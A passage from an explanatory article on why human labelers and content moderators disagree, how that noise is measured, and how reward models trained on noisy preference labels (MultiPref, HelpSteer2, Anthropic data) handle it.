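Deleting disputes raises the rate further. Dsouza and Kovatchev placed each ruling on a scale from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better) and removed the pairs on which the two students were at least three points apart. This removed 13% of the pairs. Strict agreement rose from 59% to 67%, soft agreement from 81% to 93%, and weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.64. No student had changed a ruling, and the whole gain came from dividing by a smaller total. The first public release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement, according to Zhang and colleagues, who put them back for their analysis. Anyone who measured agreement on the filtered release would have got a more flattering answer. (Whether a model learns better from filtered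 data is a separate question.)

Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement between the same researchers, using the same instructions, ranged from about 65% to about 80% depending on the pairs they compared. Agreement was lowest when both summaries came from the same trained model, and highest when one came from a simpler model and the other was written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues note that similar texts from a single model play a large part in training, so developers often need the hard comparisons.

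The PhD students may have agreed so often partly because their pairs were easier to judge. Jin and colleagues collected answers from 65 language models, and the largest had several hundred times as many parameters (a rough measure of size) as the smallest. For each prompt, they sorted the answers into five clusters and took one from each to preserve variety. The students were therefore often comparing answers that differed noticeably, and probably differed in quality too.

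MultiPref's 39% needs another adjustment before it can be compared with a disagreement rate for two people, because adding annotators makes a split more likely even if nobody becomes less consistent. Suppose four annotators judge each pair of answers and nobody chooses a tie. In a 3–1 split, three of the six possible pairings of annotators disagree, and in a 2–2 split, four do. If 39% of all answer pairs were split in one of these ways, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree on only about 20% to 26% of all answer pairs. The real figure for MultiPref will differ because its annotators could choose ties and because the 39% leaves out splits in which every preference was slight.

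Agreement changes only modestly when people score answers separately instead of comparing them directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did both, and HelpSteer2's annotators also scored each answer separately. When the researchers worked out each student's preference from the scores, strict agreement was five points lower than in the direct comparison and soft agreement was five points higher. Kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for the direct comparison.

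### What 73% agreement says about the labels

An agreement rate of 73% means that two labelers chose the same answer 73% of the time, not that 27% of the labels are wrong. OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison, so it is more useful to know how often that label differs from what most of the company's labelers would have chosen.

The answer depends on how the disagreement is distributed. Suppose first that all comparisons are equally hard, and that each labeler independently picks the majority's answer with probability *p*. Two labelers agree if both pick it or both miss it:

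$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

If two labelers agree on 73% of comparisons and every comparison is equally hard, each labeler picks the majority answer with probability *p* ≈ 0.84, so about 16% of the labels go against the majority. If instead 46% of the comparisons are obvious to everyone and the other 54% divide labelers almost evenly, two labelers still agree about 73% of the time, because they agree on all of the obvious comparisons and about half of the rest. Nearly 27% of the labels then go against the majority, all of them on the contested comparisons.

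If a company assigns comparisons at random from a large pool of labelers who work independently, the true share lies between these extremes of 16% and 27%. OpenAI released almost 65,000 of its summary comparisons, so a range like this would mean roughly 10,000 to 18,000 labels that most of the labelers would not have given. The agreement rate cannot identify those labels, and a second opinion on a small shared sample gives no information about the other comparisons.

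A label that goes against the majority is not necessarily wrong. A choice between two goldfish poems, for example, is arbitrary but not mistaken. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to differences in taste and vague prompts rather than annotators' errors. Some disagreement may also come from annotators contradicting themselves, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that they often give conflicting scores to similar prompts.

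If every comparison had a right answer, one of the two labelers would be wrong each time they disagreed. With 73% agreement, they disagree on 27% of comparisons, so at least 13.5% of their rulings would be mistakes. The error rate could be much higher, because labelers who make the same mistake still agree.

The 73% also leaves out comparisons on which someone had no preference. If the labeler who gets such a comparison picks a side, the company stores that choice like any other. Counting these comparisons would lower the agreement rate and raise the share of labels that depend on who was asked.

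## Why do reviewers disagree with each other and with themselves?

Some reviewers are stricter than their colleagues, and some pay attention to different things. Many would also change some of their own rulings if they saw the same cases again. In one small retest, people changed about a third of their choices within three days. These causes need different remedies, but a company that collects one ruling per case cannot tell them apart.

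### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise*, a summary of their book with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgment into three parts. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when one moderator removes 35 of 100 posts and a colleague removes 15. Pattern noise is a difference in what people react to. For example, two moderators may each remove 25 posts, but one is hard on insults and the other on jokes about religion. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a moderator removes the clown comment at the end of a long shift but would have kept it that morning.

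Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three kinds of noise, and that it is hard to reduce because it reflects people's values and tastes. Their examples come from fields such as criminal sentencing, so the ranking may not hold for moderators. Only occasion noise is close to random, since a strict moderator is strict every day.

Level noise matters less when labelers choose between two AI answers, because a harsh grader who takes a point off every answer will still prefer the same one.

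Some of the disagreement comes from the case itself. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as the true answer plus three kinds of error, which come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and the circumstances of the moment. Their example of a difficult item is "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. In Reddit's logs, Alipour and colleagues found that trolling and brigading (organized groups descending on a thread) made up a larger share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones, while spam and formatting violations made up a smaller share. Moderators can see bad formatting on the page, but to recognize trolling they have to guess what the writer intended.

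A company can separate lasting differences from occasion noise by having reviewers rule on the same case twice. Suppose moderator A would remove a certain post with probability *a* and moderator B with probability *b*, and each ruling is independent of the others. The chance that A and B disagree, minus the average chance that each disagrees with their own earlier ruling, is

$$[a(1-b) + b(1-a)] - [a(1-a) + b(1-b)] = (a-b)^2$$

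If reviewer A removes the same post 80% of the time and reviewer B removes it 40% of the time, they disagree with each other 56% of the time and with themselves 40% of the time on average. The 16-point difference comes from the lasting difference between the reviewers, which is level noise and pattern noise combined. A single round of rulings would show only the 56%.

### What preference labelers disagree about

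Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and developed a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new disagreements from each dataset, and could choose more than one cause per disagreement.

| Cause | What labelers disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
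| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
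| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in an answer matters | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command line and asked what to do next. The prompt allows both readings. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and one of 53.

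Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of disagreements. The percentages in each column add up to about 160%, so the average disagreement had more than one cause, and other causes may also have contributed to the disagreements counted in the 75%.

The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, because none of the ten categories covers such mistakes. The "Errors" category covers only mistakes in the AI's answers. Most pairs of answers differ in length or layout, so a researcher will usually find a sensible reason for a disagreement even if an annotator clicked the wrong button. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, although this counted only identical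 sets of causes as agreement.

### Different scores for similar prompts

A labeler may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses preference labels. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people answered the same political questions months apart and gave what amounted to random answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. People can also form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out to them, which is called a constructed preference.

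Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score how harmful a request is, without seeing a reply. *PluriHarms* (2026) covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States. The researchers used software to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. They kept pairs judged by the same annotator with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A pair counted as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

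By this measure, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable people. That follows only if the paired items deserved the same score, and many did not.

The PluriHarms figure comes from 673 comparisons, but these involve only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged four of the seven pairs to differ in harmfulness. In one, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for injuries and a slow decline. An annotator who gives the second prompt 20 more points has judged as the researchers expected, yet still adds to the inconsistency rate. The appendix implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons were of this kind. (The main text defines the categories differently, but its definition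 would produce more large differences than the 240 in the data.)

On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average scores for those two requests also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so some of the gap arose because annotators as a group found one wording more alarming, not because of individual unreliability.

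Judgments in the wrong direction are harder to explain away. In 31 of the 392 comparisons between unequal prompts, the annotator scored the worse request as more than 15 points less harmful. One annotator gave the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6. Another 47 comparisons, between equivalent prompts, had gaps of more than 30 points. Together these make 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6% of all comparisons. This narrower count, which is the paper's own, is a better guide than 36.7%, although it still depends on one researcher's view of which prompts were worse.

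A bigger problem with the PRISM figure is that the researchers matched prompts, while the annotators scored replies. The paper lists 683 similar pairs, of which 136 were inconsistent. The prompts were identical in 135 of those 136 pairs, but the replies were also identical in only 65.

The 56.4% is also hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683 (19.9%). It is closer to the result of a robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity cutoff but has 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. That is roughly 31 pairs for each of about 1,400 annotators, and most pairs have identical prompts. Few people would type the same message so often, so many of the pairs are probably different replies to a single message. Annotators are supposed to score different replies differently, so 56.4% is a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

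The clearest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, but acknowledged that others might classify them differently. They also describe PRISM scores as ratings of whole conversations, so the same reply might deserve a different score in another context. The cases show that people contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers selected only contradictions.

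### What happens when a company removes inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. This result uses another measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of an annotator's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that annotator's scores}}$$

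A ratio near 0 means that an annotator gives similar scores to everything in a theme, and a ratio of 1 means that the scores are no more alike than a random selection. But prompts on one theme can differ in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild privacy risks from serious ones looks less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt 90.

The filter also removed half of the annotators, since the researchers split them at the median, according to the appendix. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 and the appendix doesn't include the total number of prompts. The comparison also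 lacks a randomly chosen half, which would show how many verdicts change when a company drops any 50 annotators.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. Keeping only those annotators therefore also selects for strictness, and some of the flipped verdicts may reflect level noise. The result is good evidence that majority verdicts depend on which annotators a company keeps, but not that the removed annotators' rulings were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

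### The same choice three days later

A retest avoids the problem of similar prompts by showing people exactly the same case again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of AI assistants that remember their users, had participants compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better.

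These people judged answers to their own questions, so they had little reason to misunderstand what the user wanted. The researchers had also selected answers that differed substantially, so the pairs should not have been unusually close. Some of the 32% may not be full reversals, since the form also allowed "about the same".

If each person picked their usual favourite with the same probability every time, that probability would be 80%, because two choices would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). One label in five would contradict the labeler's usual choice. These estimates are imprecise because the sample is small. If the 75 choices were independent, the 68% would be compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 77%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

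The similarity between the 32% in the retest and the 27% disagreement between different labelers at OpenAI doesn't show that occasion noise explains nearly all disagreement. The OpenAI labelers were comparing summaries, while the retest participants each judged their own questions, and nobody else's rulings on those questions are available. To apply the formula for moderators A and B, a study would need repeat rulings and second opinions on the same cases.

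People were only partly consistent in other retests too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. They repeated the exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the changes, because they gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks where the two answers were identical. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites an older study of 17 crowdsourced datasets on the sentiment of texts, in which self-agreement never exceeded a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 and was sometimes below 0.5.

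People may be more consistent about where something happens in a text than about what to call it. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled them, then did it again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A moderator might similarly notice the same offensive sentence each time but call it harassment one month and hate speech the next. That is speculation, because none of these retests involved content moderators.

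### Which remedy fits which cause

Sibony and Sunstein recommend combining several judgments, writing guidelines and breaking a decision into separate questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest different treatment for genuine preferences, unstable ones and answers with no preference behind them. Applied to moderation and preference labeling, their advice leads roughly to this:

| Cause | How it shows up | Remedy to try first |
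|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One reviewer removes far more of the same posts | Compare removal rates and agree where the line is |
| Pattern noise under a common rule | Reviewers repeatedly split on one kind of post | Clarify the rule, or ask separately about target, threat and context |
| Genuine differences in taste | Labelers disagree but repeat their own choices | Keep the split in the data |
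| Occasion noise | Reviewers change their own rulings | Combine independent rulings from several people |
| Vague prompt or missing context | Reviewers answer different questions | Rewrite the prompt or show the context |
| No preference | Scores vary widely on trivial content | Offer a tie, and exclude or downweight the answers |

Using the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. Ten votes on the PostgreSQL prompt would only show how many people read it each way, and a clearer rulebook does little for a moderator who knows the rules but is tired. Giving labelers the same cases again can also miss disagreements between them. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can repeat every choice perfectly and still disagree with each other.

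Companies probably cannot avoid retests by screening applicants, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

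They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough for a reliable estimate, which seems optimistic. For a labeler who repeats 70% of their choices, 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 points either way, too wide to rule out that the labeler is picking between two answers at random. The 100 repeats per person in their own example would reduce the margin to about nine points.

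## Do inconsistent rulings average out when a model is trained on them?

Inconsistent rulings average out when a model learns from many independent rulings on similar cases and fewer than half of those rulings are wrong. Experiments with randomly reversed labels mostly support this. But averaging recovers only the majority's view, so the model may not learn that reviewers disagreed. Averaging also fails on rare cases and on errors that follow a pattern.

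### Why a model can be more accurate than its labels

Suppose 100 nearly identical posts go to different moderators, who remove 70 and keep 30. As with the clown comment, each label's push on the score is proportional to the gap. If the classifier gives all such posts the score *s*, the removals push the score up by 70(1 − *s*) in total and the keeps push it down by 30*s*. The pushes cancel out when

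$$70(1-s) = 30s, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.7$$

The classifier therefore learns to output the share of moderators who would remove such a post, even though every training label was a yes or no. With a single cutoff at 0.5, it removes all 100 posts, as a majority vote would.

The same arithmetic can correct mistakes. If the policy has a right answer and each moderator independently gets it wrong 30% of the time, posts that break the rules get 70% "remove" labels and posts that follow them get 30%. A cutoff at 0.5 then sorts both kinds correctly. With an error rate of *e*, the two shares are 1 − *e* and *e*, so the gap between them is 1 − 2*e*. The gap shrinks to zero when half the labels are wrong, and above that error rate the classifier learns the opposite of the policy.

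*Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments* (Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect at CERN, where rotating staff check whether detector data look normal. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial charts and randomly reversed 30% of the correct labels. A small neural network trained on these labels became more accurate than the labels, which were right 70% of the time. The researchers treat this as a long-known ability of machine learning and cite a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari. Their simulation met the ideal conditions, with a known right answer and independent errors. They expect the main difficulty in real use to be bias among the staff, which the simulation left out.

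### One ruling or twenty-five

Suppose 70% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of post. If a company stores one reviewer's ruling and applies it to every later post of that kind, there is a 30% chance that the ruling came from the minority. All the later posts then stay up, although most reviewers would remove them.

If 25 reviewers rule independently and the model follows the majority, the minority view wins only when 12 or fewer of them choose removal:

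$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{25-k} \approx 0.02$$

The chance falls from 30% to about 2%. It falls much more slowly when opinion is closer to even:

| Independent rulings | 70% would remove | 60% would remove | 55% would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 5 | 16% | 32% | 41% |
| 25 | 2% | 15% | 31% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 16% |

*Chance that the minority view wins*

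If moderators split 55–45 on a post, it takes more than 400 rulings to bring the chance that most rulings favor the minority view down to 2%. Many of the posts that platforms escalate may be this close. The rulings also have to be independent. With a 70–30 split, if one moderator with a fixed view makes all 25 rulings, the chance is still 30%.

Training on inconsistent rulings can lead to minority capture, in which a view that most reviewers reject decides every later case. It can also lead to lost dissent, in which the majority view decides every later case and the 30% who disagreed no longer have any effect. More rulings make minority capture rarer but lost dissent more likely. Someone who wrote such a post had a 30% chance of keeping it up when individual reviewers decided, but has no chance once a model follows the majority.

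A platform may want that, because it means similar posts are treated alike. The platform loses nothing of value if the 30% had misread the rules, but if they had reasonably interpreted an ambiguous post, it now treats a close call as certain.

Training doesn't necessarily erase disagreement among reviewers, since a score of 0.7 still reflects the split. An operator with cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.9 would send a post with that score to a person, while an operator with a single cutoff at 0.5 would remove it. Similarly, a 70–30 split between two AI answers corresponds to a lead of 0.85 points in a reward model, but a developer who always picks the highest-scoring answer gets the same one whether the lead is 0.85 or 8.

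Measuring the split also takes more rulings than finding the majority. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that estimating the split on a preference pair to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 81 people for a 70–30 split and 97 for an even one. Open datasets usually have one label per pair, and Lin and colleagues consider it unacceptably costly to collect so many more.

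### Rare cases

A model can average rulings only across cases it treats as similar, so even a million labels on other subjects do little to help with a new insult. If the insult appears in three posts in the training data, the model has three relevant rulings. If reviewers split 70–30 on such posts, the minority view will get at least two of the three rulings 22% of the time.

Theory supports the same conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) shows mathematically that DPO and related methods need considerably more data to keep errors low when the labels are very noisy or when the preferred and rejected answers are hard to tell apart.

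### Memorized labels

A large model can also memorize individual labels. If reviewers removed 70 of 100 similar posts, the model might use incidental details, such as a typo or a name, to score those 70 near 1 and the other 30 near 0, instead of scoring all 100 at 0.7. Its score for a new post then depends on which old post the new one most resembles, so a single odd ruling can determine how it scores near-copies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorize erroneous patterns in this way.

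How far inconsistent rulings average out depends partly on how often the model sees each label. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with five passes through HelpSteer2. The labels recorded which answer was better and by how much, on a seven-level scale. The model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of the training pairs but only 29.7% of new ones. It may have memorized some labels, although models usually do somewhat better on data they were trained on.

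Even then, memorization was limited. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every label with a random one, a similar model's performance on its training data barely improved over the five passes. CERN's network probably could not memorize much, since its hidden layer had only ten units for 2,000 labels.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Errors can fail to average out even when the error rate for the whole dataset is below one half. Suppose a quarter of harmless posts contain a certain slang word, and moderators wrongly remove 65% of those posts but only 5% of the other harmless posts. The error rate across all harmless posts is 20%, yet a classifier that can recognize the word will learn to remove harmless posts that contain it. More labels of the same kind will make it more confident.

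In some datasets, the overall error rate is above one half. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the true task reward in two datasets about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random choices would contradict it only about half the time, so unless the samples were small, the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measured, although the paper treats the disagreement as noise. A model trained on enough of these labels would learn the annotators' standard.

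Mistakes in recording choices can form a pattern too. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

Labelers may not notice when a system records the wrong choice. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI answers and then explain some of their choices. In four of the 20 comparisons, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. Many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected, so a written justification is poor evidence that the stored label is the one the labeler intended.

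### What happens when researchers reverse labels on purpose

Experimenters can measure the effect of errors by adding a known number to a dataset. Wu cites a 2024 study by Shen, Sharma and Qin as evidence that reward models withstand random reversals of up to 30% or 40% of the labels. Wu confirmed in a separate experiment that accuracy holds up well, but also found changes that accuracy doesn't reflect.

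Wu took 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data and randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained two sets of reward models on the data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. Each model went through the data only once, which left little opportunity for memorization. Wu tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

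Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. However, the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one halved when an estimated 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The lead shrinks partly because a reward model should learn a smaller one from such data. If 95% of labelers prefer answer A, the best-fitting lead is about 2.9 points. Swapping 16% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 81% and the best-fitting lead to 1.4 points. A still scores higher, and the smaller lead correctly describes the altered labels. The larger model kept its lead longer than this calculation predicts, so the calculation doesn't fully explain the results.

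The model's individual preferences changed more than its accuracy did. The smaller model trained with 10% swaps preferred a different answer from the one trained without swaps on 11% of the test pairs. Roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes canceled out and accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of the changes would probably have happened without any swaps, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models.

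Wu then tested whether the damage would affect the answers users see. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each altered reward model selected the answers it scored highest, and a reward model trained without swaps scored the selections. Choosing among more answers helped less as the share of swapped labels rose. At 50% it didn't help at all, because when half the labels are reversed, they contain no information about which answer people preferred. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its selections higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

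The experiment measures the effect of *added* errors, because the original labels were already in dispute. Wu's 50 participants matched the stored choices only 56.1% of the time. The test labels and the reward model that scored the final picks came from the same disputed data.

Afsharrad and colleagues used a different kind of noise. They replaced a share of HelpSteer2's labels with random draws from the seven-level scale. Three of the seven levels favor A, three favor B and one is a tie, so a random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of them, which makes this a milder test than a 25% swap. RewardBench, the first benchmark they used, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score:

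| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench average | Difficult chat questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 67.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% |

With half the labels replaced, the model lost about two points on safety questions and nine on difficult chat questions. The errors therefore averaged out much better where the right answer was clearer. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the model's average score barely changed with 25% of the labels replaced and fell from 65.4% to 62.9% with half replaced.

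The researchers also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved labels one level up or down the scale. RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when every label had moved. But each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the noise was effectively random. The errors tended to cancel out, and most did not change which answer was rated better. The experiment did not test errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, such as moving every label toward the longer one.

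*RLTHF* (2025) describes a DPO experiment that tried to remove errors instead of adding them. Researchers used a model to find suspect labels and reversed them, which changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a dataset of summaries. With these changes, the DPO-trained models' win rate against the version with no preference training rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on Anthropic's data and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries.

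If the original errors had fully averaged out, correcting them should have made little difference, which is roughly what happened with the summaries. The larger gain on Anthropic's data suggests that some errors there had not averaged out. That gain is weaker evidence that the reversed labels were wrong, because reversing every label a model disagrees with also makes the data more uniform and therefore easier to learn.

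### Reward models remain confident when people are divided

The experiments with reversed labels mostly test whether a model recovers the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model also learns how much people disagree. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each dataset. The models in the table learned from labels that combined the annotators' rulings, for instance by majority vote.

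For MultiPref, the table shows the average share of people that the reward model predicted would prefer the answer it ranked higher. For HelpSteer2, it shows the average gap between the two answers' scores, which another type of reward model predicted on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Annotators' rulings | MultiPref: expected share | HelpSteer2: score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 78.6% | 1.57 |
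| Mostly called it a tie | 66% | 0.86 |
| Divided over the better answer | 79.8% | 1.22 |

The MultiPref model's predictions were as confident for the divided pairs as for the agreed ones, although the agreed pairs should have had more support on average. Each pair had four annotators, so the largest majority in a divided pair was 3–1, or 75%, which is less than the model's average prediction of 79.8%. Comparing those two percentages slightly overstates the model's error, because four people are a small sample. If 80% of all labelers preferred one answer, a group of four would still be divided 59% of the time.

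On HelpSteer2, the score gap did shrink when people were divided, from 1.57 to 1.22. For pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34. The model had picked up some of the disagreement, but not enough for its score gaps to be a useful sign of it. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a small gap identified strongly divided pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The HelpSteer2 model scored 0.488 and the MultiPref model 0.458.

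Keeping every annotator's ruling as a separate label did not solve the problem, even though the training data then recorded the disagreements. The MultiPref model trained this way became less confident overall, and its expected share on agreed pairs dropped from 79% to 67%, but its score for detecting divided pairs also fell slightly, to 0.438. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, so the text must contain some clues about which pairs will divide people.

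Larger models had the same problem. Two public reward models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.494 and 0.400 on the same test. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In a related test, a language model that compared answers directly picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that reviewers disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. Replacing a reward model with an AI judge may therefore not fix the overconfidence.

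Recording the strength of each preference may help. Afsharrad and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, trained only on which answer was better, with one also trained on how much better it was. On RewardBench, the ordinary model made 433 errors and the other made 282. When the second model scored the wrong answer higher, it did so by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model, although the two models may not use the same scale. The method uses the strength of preference recorded in the label, which doesn't measure how many people disagreed with it.

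### Are random reversals a fair stand-in for disagreement?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly reversing a fixed share of labels as a standard way to simulate noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations. This method models a labeler's occasional misclicks reasonably well, but it models subjective disagreement poorly because such disagreement clusters in particular kinds of cases.

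Two recent papers build this clustering into their methods. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* assumes more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a reversal depend on the content and on how the two answers relate. Lin and colleagues found a pattern that fits this assumption when they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs whose answers a reward model scored furthest apart, GPT-4 matched the stored label 83% of the time. Among the pairs scored closest together, it matched less than half the time.

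Wu tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by swapping 30% of the labels in three ways. Random swaps changed the smaller model's preferred answer on 20% of the test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest leads changed 23%, while swapping those with the smallest leads changed 40%. Wu argues that close pairs disproportionately influence what a reward model learns. This is plausible, because training changes the model most on pairs that it has not yet ranked confidently.

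However, the targeted swaps were more extreme than ordinary disagreement. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas labelers who find two answers equally good would split about evenly. The 40% figure therefore shows that the same overall error rate can do twice as much damage, but not how much damage real disagreement does.

Treating inconsistent rulings as random reversals also assumes that there was a right label to begin with. *When Human Preferences Flip* makes this assumption too, since it attributes reversals to outside causes such as distraction or deliberate tampering. The best model ignores a misclick, but if labelers prefer different poems about goldfish, there is no original label to recover, and a model that ignores the minority learns something false about what people like.

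It is unclear what share of labels should be reversed. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy, but only 3.6% of those in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Yet in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a separate reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the stored choices in HelpSteer and three other open datasets. Those disagreements could reflect labeling errors, reward model errors or differences in taste.

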